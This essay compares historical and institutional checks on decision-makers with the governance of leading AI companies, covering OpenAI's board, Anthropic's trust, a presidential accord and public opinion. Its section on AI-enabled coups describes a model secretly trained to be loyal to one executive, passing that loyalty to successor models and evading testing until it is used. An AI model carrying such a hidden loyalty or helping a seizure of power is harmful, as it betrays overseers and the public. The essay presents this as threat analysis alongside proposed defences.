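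The emperors before Marcus had no surviving sons, so they could adopt an heir without passing over a son. Marcus had a son, Commodus, and made him co-emperor at about 15. Passing him over might have started a civil war, since soldiers often rallied to an emperor's son. Commodus became sole ruler at 18, neglected the government and fought as a gladiator. Because no court or assembly could remove him, conspirators had him strangled in 192, and a civil war followed.

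An unusually wise ruler therefore made one of the worst appointments in Roman history, and nobody had the power to correct it. The Venetians would have blocked it, because by then a doge's son had no claim to succeed his father.

### Experts with one job

Modern governments often hand control of interest rates to an independent central bank because politicians can gain from breaking their promises. Suppose a government promises 2 per cent inflation, and workers agree pay rises on that basis. The government then cuts interest rates just before an election, so firms hire more people and inflation rises to 4 per cent. Workers learn to ask for 4 per cent next time, and the country then has higher inflation without the extra jobs.

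The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint someone to run the central bank who dislikes inflation more than the public does. On this view, the appointee needs a known bias that offsets the government's, but needn't be the wisest person available. Such a bias is easier to recognise than wisdom.

Several features also make the job easier to supervise. The goal is narrow, and statisticians publish inflation figures every month. Central bankers make the same kind of decision several times a year, so they build up the track record that Goldman's novices need. In Britain, the governor must explain in a public letter if inflation misses its target by more than one percentage point. Parliament set the bank's goal and can change it by passing a law.

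The evidence that central bank independence works is reasonably good but disputed. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) found that independence lowers inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. Using laws from 155 countries between 1972 and 2023, the paper estimates that moving from the least independent quarter of central banks to the most independent would eventually cut annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in a rich country and 10.3 in a developing one. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* (Jung, Romelli and Farvaque) found that large reforms take about ten years to have their full effect on the growth of the money supply and work best in democracies.

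Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi are the main statistical critics of the claim that central bank independence lowers inflation. In *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (2020), they tried to allow for the possibility that countries adopt independence because of their past inflation or politics. They report in a VoxEU column that ten years of independence in 60 countries changed inflation by an average of 0.01 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.48 to 1.50, which includes a useful reduction. Their data cover only 1998 to 2010, when inflation was already low in many countries, so independence had less room to reduce it.

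*The Myth of Central Bank Independence* argues that legal independence predicts results poorly, and that accountability and transparency matter more. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) partly supports this. It examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies, using news reports to judge which were politically motivated. After the politically motivated changes, interest rates fell, growth rose temporarily and inflation increased. In countries where most changes were political, people expected long-term inflation about one percentage point above the official target. Expectations showed no similar relationship with legal independence.

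When a politically appointed governor held unorthodox views, long-term inflation expectations rose by 0.5 to 1 point within two years, but they didn't change when the appointee was orthodox. So even when an institution is well designed, a government can undo much of the design by choosing the wrong person to lead it.

Legal protection also depends on someone to enforce it. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court blocked the dismissal by five votes to four because Trump hadn't given her a proper chance to answer the allegations (Khaleej Times, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook*, 2026).

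The court ruled narrowly, leaving lower courts to examine the allegations. Commercial Record's *What the Supreme Court's Ruling Means for Federal Reserve Independence* (2026) noted that the court didn't explain in much detail what counts as cause. On the same day, the court let presidents dismiss the heads of other agencies at will. One more vote the other way might have ended a protection that Congress created in 1913.

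A central bank is a poor model for a steward whose goal nobody can state precisely. If a government told a committee of experts to "make the technology go well", no monthly figure would show whether it had succeeded, and the government would struggle to tell a bad committee from an unlucky one.

### Scientists who held back

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves before any law required it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

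The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They agreed that low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside. They ruled out the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned much of this into rules for the scientists it funded, and later relaxed them as the work proved safer than many had feared.

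Asilomar is encouraging because the people who understood the risk raised it themselves, even though doing so delayed their research. A warning that goes against the speaker's interest is better evidence than most expert testimony. But conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and the first big genetic engineering company, Genentech, wasn't founded until 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that a similar meeting would be much harder once many scientists worked for companies. The organisers also kept biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda, and invited hardly anyone to speak for the public.

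Biologists are now trying something similar with mirror life. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, and living things use only one form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards making mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that bacteria built from the opposite forms might escape both the immune systems of people, animals and plants and the viruses that normally kill bacteria. They recommended that nobody make such bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work.

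They thought anyone would need at least ten years to build one, which leaves time to agree on rules before a company has a product to defend. Researchers have since met to discuss which work to restrict. Some chemists worry that the restrictions will be too broad, because mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, might make longer-lasting medicines. Nobody knows whether the restraint will last, since researchers have had little temptation to abandon it so far.

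A profession's disapproval doesn't stop everyone. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a court then sent him to prison.

### Ireland's citizens' assembly

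Citizens' assemblies bring together ordinary people, chosen partly at random, to study a question and make recommendations. Ireland's are the best known because some led to changes in its constitution. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended legalizing same-sex marriage in 2013, and voters approved it two years later.

The next assembly considered abortion, which the constitution had banned in nearly all cases since 1983. It had 99 citizens and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. A polling company recruited the citizens door to door to match the population in age, sex, region and social class. Over five weekends from November 2016 to April 2017, they heard from doctors, lawyers, philosophers and campaigners on both sides, discussed the subject in small groups and voted by secret ballot. Eighty-seven per cent voted against keeping the ban unchanged, and 64 per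 cent thought abortion should be available without a woman having to give a reason.

Many politicians thought the recommendations went further than the public would accept. A parliamentary committee supported most of them, and in May 2018 the public voted by 66 per cent to 34 to remove the ban. Abortion without a stated reason became legal up to 12 weeks of pregnancy.

The close match between the assembly and the electorate suggests that its members represented the public fairly well, but it doesn't show that they were right. The assembly's main achievement was to help politicians face a decision they had avoided for decades. The referendum gave the result an authority that 99 people couldn't have.

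The most serious objection is that organisers can steer an assembly without interfering with its members. In Ireland, parliament chose the subject, and the chair and a small group of advisers chose most of the speakers. If organisers invite five experts who think a dam is safe and one who doesn't, even an honest and attentive assembly will probably conclude that it is safe. Ireland reduced this danger by broadcasting the sessions and publishing thousands of submissions from the public, so critics could see what the members had heard. That would help less with a new technology that few outsiders understand.

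Recruitment can also go wrong. In 2018 the organisers discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through people he knew, though they joined too late to affect the abortion votes. Governments can also ignore or alter what an assembly proposes. A later assembly recommended replacing the constitution's words about women's duties in the home, but the government wrote its own version. In March 2024 about two-thirds of voters rejected one proposed change and nearly three-quarters rejected the other.

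### What the safeguards need

Several features recur in the cases that went well. Nobody chose their own successor, the people who selected a decision-maker were different from those who judged the results, and somebody outside could say no. Each safeguard also depends on conditions that a civilisational decision may not meet:

| Safeguard | Where it helped | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing by lot | Athens, Venice, Ireland | An honest draw, and enough suitable people to draw from |
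| Regular votes on whether to keep someone | Athens | Time to act before the damage is done |
| Investigation after office | Athens, Venice | A court the official doesn't control, and harm that a penalty can deter |
| A narrow goal with published results | Central banks | Many similar decisions, and agreement about what counts as success |
| A voluntary pause | Asilomar | Few people able to do the work, and soon afterwards a funder to enforce the rules |
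| A public vote on the proposal | Ireland | A question voters can understand, and time to debate it |

Regular votes, investigations and published results all depend on repeated decisions, and term limits assume there will be another term. Lotteries, large majorities, pauses and public votes are the main precautions that can still help with a single irreversible decision, but they all take time that a country in a race may not think it has.

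An outside enforcer also needs some power over the decision-maker. American biologists followed the 1976 rules partly because they needed grants, and Venetian doges had no army of their own to defy the nobles with. Roman emperors depended mainly on their soldiers, so in practice only soldiers and assassins could remove a bad one.

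## How control of advanced AI has been assigned

A few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and their founders wrote most of the rules about who controls them. Some founders worried about giving one person too much power and tried to prevent it. OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to remove the chief executive, but when they did, he returned to the job within a week.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

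OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Farrow and Marantz discuss their New Yorker investigation in the WNYC Studios interview *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They say Altman recruited scientists by telling them that he shared their fear of AI and that a non-profit would put safety first. One of those scientists, Ilya Sutskever, turned down $6 million a year at Google to join.

In 2019 the non-profit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and kept control of it. According to TIME, Altman had helped design the structure, under which the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On paper this was a strong check, because directors with no duty to investors could dismiss the chief executive.

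In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom owned valuable shares, then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

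OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but when they did so in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The directors then had to choose between reinstating him and losing most of the company's employees. Venice's nobles, by contrast, could force out a doge because he couldn't take the city with him.

None of this shows the board was right about Altman. The board explained very little in public, and Farrow thinks it handled the dismissal badly. A law firm hired after his return concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The employees' support is also some evidence in his favor, since many of them had worked with him, but it is weaker evidence because they stood to lose money when he left.

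In 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Farrow says that OpenAI now functions as a for-profit business, while its lawyers say that the non-profit's board still runs it. Both descriptions could be accurate. The board can still dismiss a chief executive, but its members may hesitate to do so because, after the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left.

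### What the reporters found

Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people connected with Altman and spoke to him repeatedly. They also obtained the memos that Sutskever, by then a director, had compiled before Altman's dismissal. Sutskever had concluded that Altman wasn't "the guy who should have his finger on the button".

The dismissal, the memos and the board's stated reason are on record. Much of the rest depends on accounts of private conversations. Several people alleged that Altman had misled directors and executives about which safety tests a product needed. According to someone who was present, Altman accused Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who then worked at OpenAI, of plotting against him, and named a colleague as his source. The colleague denied being the source, and Altman then denied having made the accusation.

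The reporters also say that OpenAI's leaders discussed a plan to make countries including China and Russia bid against one another for the company's technology. Some employees threatened to resign over it. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it considered, and it never carried out the plan.

Altman told the reporters that he avoids conflict and has long tried too hard to please people. He acknowledged that this had caused problems, and said he had changed over time and had to adapt to new circumstances. Marantz isn't satisfied with this explanation. Altman once wrote that AI might wipe out humanity, and Marantz says Altman has since redefined the danger without citing any research that made him less worried.

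Farrow thinks Altman usually believes what he is saying at the time, and doesn't consider him a villain. The reporters found no single piece of evidence that settled the matter, only a long pattern of smaller incidents. They also spent months investigating lurid claims about Altman's private life, which rivals were spreading, and found nothing to support them.

Few people have been examined more thoroughly than Altman, yet well-informed people still disagree about him, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to recognise a steward. If his critics are right that he tells people what they want to hear, he would also do well in most interviews. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The danger of leaving that decision to one person is a reason for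 outside review whether or not the allegations are true, and it applies equally to the head of any other AI company.

### What the lawsuit settled

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left in 2018. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, "stole a charity" by turning it into a business. He wanted the court to remove both men and undo the restructuring.

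*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the evidence included hundreds of pages of private messages and notes, among them Brockman's diaries and texts in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed a possible joint bid for OpenAI. Former directors testified about why they had dismissed Altman, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

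OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no promise that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. They said he had pushed for a for-profit company himself, tried to control it and left when he failed, then sued only after starting a competitor, xAI. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

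On 18 May 2026 the nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise, and both Musk's accusation and OpenAI's account of his motives remain disputed. Musk said he would appeal.

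The public saw the diaries and texts only because a very rich competitor was willing to pay for a trial. People who simply worry about what OpenAI builds would have found it much harder to bring such a case.

### Anthropic's founders and their trust

Anthropic's seven founders all worked at OpenAI before they started their own company in 2021. They sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before, sets out who controls it:

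| Who | How they get a say | What they control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| Founder LLC | The seven founders, with one vote each | 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the other three directors |
| Public shareholders | Anyone who buys ordinary shares | The remaining 49.9 per cent |
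| Employees | Staff who aren't founders | Votes on a few special matters |

Four of the seven founders are a majority, so they can outvote all the public shareholders on those matters. They cannot choose most of the board, because the trust holds that power.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and its purpose of developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law does little to enforce this. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that this legal form gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created the trust partly because the law lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable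 to the public.

Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Anthropic says the trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with" the company. Trustees have included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist.

The trust has less power than its four board seats suggest. NDTV Profit points out that the filing gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so it would have to persuade or replace directors who could. Vacancies can weaken it further. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the four seats was vacant early in October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two sides had disagreed about him.

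Under the new arrangements, the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Before the share sale, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders overrule the trust without its consent, and guessed that any such power was in the trust's own agreement, which is not public.

OpenAI's staff overruled their board by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its staff a formal part in doing something similar. Under its unusual voting system, Thezvi explains, an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more influence to people who have given up money, and a pledge is harder to fake than an answer on a wisdom questionnaire.

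### The case for the founders, and against

A company that answers only to investors will find it hard to delay a profitable product that might be dangerous. The founders' votes protect Anthropic from that pressure, and the trust brings in people who gain nothing from a higher share price. None of the seven founders, who have worked together for years, can direct the founders' votes alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a founder can lose their place by resigning, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause".

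The founders can also point to some costly decisions. They restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at cyberattack and defence. They chose not to build image and video generators, which would probably have sold well, and pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity. But giving up money does not show that they would give up power, and they kept most of the votes.

The main objection is that the stewards chose themselves. The company's filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped" for the role, but the founders run the company. They also created the body that gives them their votes, and company executives picked the first trustees. Venice, by contrast, took care to separate the people who chose a doge from the people who would benefit from the choice. Glück and colleagues noted that truly wise people are unlikely to call themselves wise, but a document written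 to sell shares is likely to praise the founders however modest they are.

Every company's founders appoint themselves, and no public body had offered to choose better ones. That is a fair defence of running a business, but a much weaker defence of making decisions for people who never bought anything from the company. Anthropic's filing lists human extinction among the risks. Anthropic also admits in the filing, as the Los Angeles Times commentary notes, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

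Trustees who choose new trustees might also slowly become more alike, as Popper feared. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body but not like an AI safety body. If so, its trustees might fail to notice a dangerous model even if they would notice a dishonest executive.

The founders' special votes start to lapse once no more than two founders or their successors remain. The board will then split into three groups serving overlapping three-year terms, KSL reports. The overlapping terms make it harder for an outsider to take over the company quickly, or for anyone to replace a bad board quickly. Thezvi expects the change to come well after the period in which Anthropic thinks the most important decisions about AI will be made.

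Other leading companies have simpler arrangements. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of the votes at Google's parent company. Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. Google's laboratory DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. OpenAI and Anthropic attract more criticism partly because they made promises that people can check, but companies that never promised outside control deserve at least as much scrutiny.

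### Presidents and other governments

An elected government has a claim to authority that no company founder has. A syndicated column in DT Next (2026) describes a hypothetical start to the Cold War in which the heads of weapons manufacturers controlled the nuclear arsenal. It concludes that people "we did not elect and cannot trust" hold a similar power today.

In September 2026, Axios reported that Donald Trump thinks the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Popper would have objected to relying on a leader's personal qualities. Even people who think Trump fits the description can't know who will be president in ten years, and any powers he claims will pass to that person.

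Presidents can also have private interests. The DT Next column cites a Washington Post report that Trump's holding in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, grew from at most $1.3 million at the end of 2024 to at least $13 million in 2026. The increase doesn't show that the shares influenced any decision. But a novice judging an expert would want to know about them, and should also ask about the financial interests of founders whose fortunes depend on AI.

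On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Research grants backed the Asilomar rules, but the accord has no similar backing, so a company that broke it would risk mainly its reputation and the president's anger.

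A dispute earlier that year showed how much pressure a government can put on an AI company. Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon then called the company a national security risk, and Trump barred federal agencies from using its products. Anthropic sued. OpenAI soon agreed to its own contract with the Pentagon. Marantz says Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits while privately negotiating for the work.

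People who distrust the government may admire Anthropic for refusing. Others may reasonably ask why a private company should decide what an elected government's army can do. Either way, one company's refusal is a weak check if the government can go to a competitor.

Amodei would prefer "some kind of joint governance" of AI by elected governments, though he said it would take years and he wasn't sure about handing his company over. When a CBS interviewer asked in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he answered, "To the right combination of governments", according to the newsletter Obsolete. He worries that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

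One democracy is more likely to turn tyrannical than several are to do so at once. But the democracies would have to agree with each other, and the countries that discussed international control of atomic energy in 1946 did not. Obsolete also points out that Amodei has said very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right, the companies would have to make the first big decisions before any joint body existed.

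### How a small group could seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if AI replaced most of the accomplices a coup needs. If each person in a plot independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, a plot that needs 20 people has about a 12 per cent chance of staying secret (0.9²⁰). If AI systems could do the work of 17 of them, that chance would rise to about 73 per cent (0.9³).

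The plotters could be company executives, military officers or a head of state who already holds office legally. Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers, and suggest checks that roughly correspond to them:

| Danger | Proposed checks |
| --- | --- |
| A leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader | Build systems that follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power |
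| Someone gives AI systems a secret loyalty while building them | Have independent experts examine the systems, and stop any insider from altering them alone |
| A small group is the only one with access to the most capable systems | Give other bodies access to those systems, and buy military AI from several suppliers |

The second danger, an AI system secretly loyal to one person, is the least familiar. If an executive secretly trains a model to favour him, and engineers then use that model to help build the next one, the loyalty could be passed on. Years later the army might buy a descendant of the first model, test it thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the system behaves well until the executive needs it.

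No coup has happened this way, so the argument rests on what AI might become able to do. Most of the proposed checks don't require anyone to recognise wisdom, which is a great advantage. Looking for a hidden loyalty in an AI system is technically difficult, but it is a much better defined task than judging an executive's character.

The checks still need people to impose them, and a company head or president who wants power has little reason to bring in examiners. Somebody also has to decide what a system should refuse. A model that won't help with illegal orders needs a standard for what is legal, and at present the company that trains it sets much of that standard. Sharing access is also risky, because a system that helps a parliament watch a president might also help a thief or a terrorist, so the other bodies given access would have to be chosen carefully.

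### Whether AI systems should decide

If people can't find a wise enough human, some may want to let a machine decide. In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether anyone in their industry wants this. Citing unnamed sources, Axios reported on 25 November that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems.

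Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced. He called it "absurd to suggest" that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have long claimed it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, but that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for better or faster decisions. He thought this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". His argument is close to Estlund's reply to an expert who claims the right to rule.

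Others had already spoken against handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and called curing cancer in exchange for losing all control "a terrible sales pitch". Musk again warned that people would be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that expecting a handover is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and added that some people think it's good, but not everyone does.

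These companies all compete, and a reputation for wanting machines to rule would hurt any of them. Amodei accused some of his rivals of repeating slogans while selling much the same products, but his critics can quote him too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports that in February, speaking of some "life-critical, safety-critical cases", he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Obsolete quotes an old internal slide by another founder, Jared Kaplan, with a question about Anthropic's vision of a better world and, in brackets, the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase might have been a plan, a joke or a provocation, and the slide alone doesn't show which.

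In his defence, Amodei distinguishes governing a society from doing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The distinction is clear in those examples, but less so elsewhere. A town council might let an AI system sort applications for housing, then rank them, then propose the rules for ranking them. Each step looks like a task. After a few years the councillors may be approving decisions they no longer know how to question, although nobody voted to be governed by AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence in roughly this way.

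AI companies face the same difficulty in their own work. Amodei wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models "fully autonomously", without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Yet the company says Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. thezvi reads the filing as showing that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to fall behind its competitors if this plan fails. People can remain formally in charge of such work while competition leaves them less and less time to understand it.

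### A decision nobody put to the public

Obsolete makes a more basic objection to everyone in this argument, which is that a democratic process "would start with deciding whether to build it in the first place". No such process took place. In an earlier project, Anthropic and a non-profit organisation asked about 1,000 Americans what principles Claude should follow, but Anthropic decided whether to use the answers and didn't ask whether Claude should exist.

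The public didn't vote on whether to develop advanced AI, but it didn't vote on the printing press or the motor car either, and inventors would achieve little if they had to ask first. Elected governments could also forbid more powerful AI, and mostly haven't. These arguments would be convincing for an ordinary product, which people can refuse to buy, but they are less convincing for one whose makers say it might kill everybody. A government's failure to stop something is also weak evidence that its voters agreed to it.

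In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Sixty-two per cent had little or no confidence in the government, and 59 per cent had little or none in the companies. Among about 1,000 AI experts, the figures were only slightly lower, at 53 and 55 per cent.

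In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted certain governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own, 53 per cent the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. This gives some support to Amodei's idea of shared oversight, because much of the world would not accept the two countries that lead in AI as stewards of the technology.

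The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of question. None of these polls asked people to choose a steward, and all of them were taken before AI agents hacked real companies in 2026, so opinions may have changed.

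*Obsolete* suggests putting at least one question, whether to let AI systems build their own successors, to a citizens' assembly or a referendum. Ireland's process for abortion, a familiar subject, took eighteen months. A vote on AI would require people to judge a technology that changes every few months, and the result would bind only the country that held the vote.
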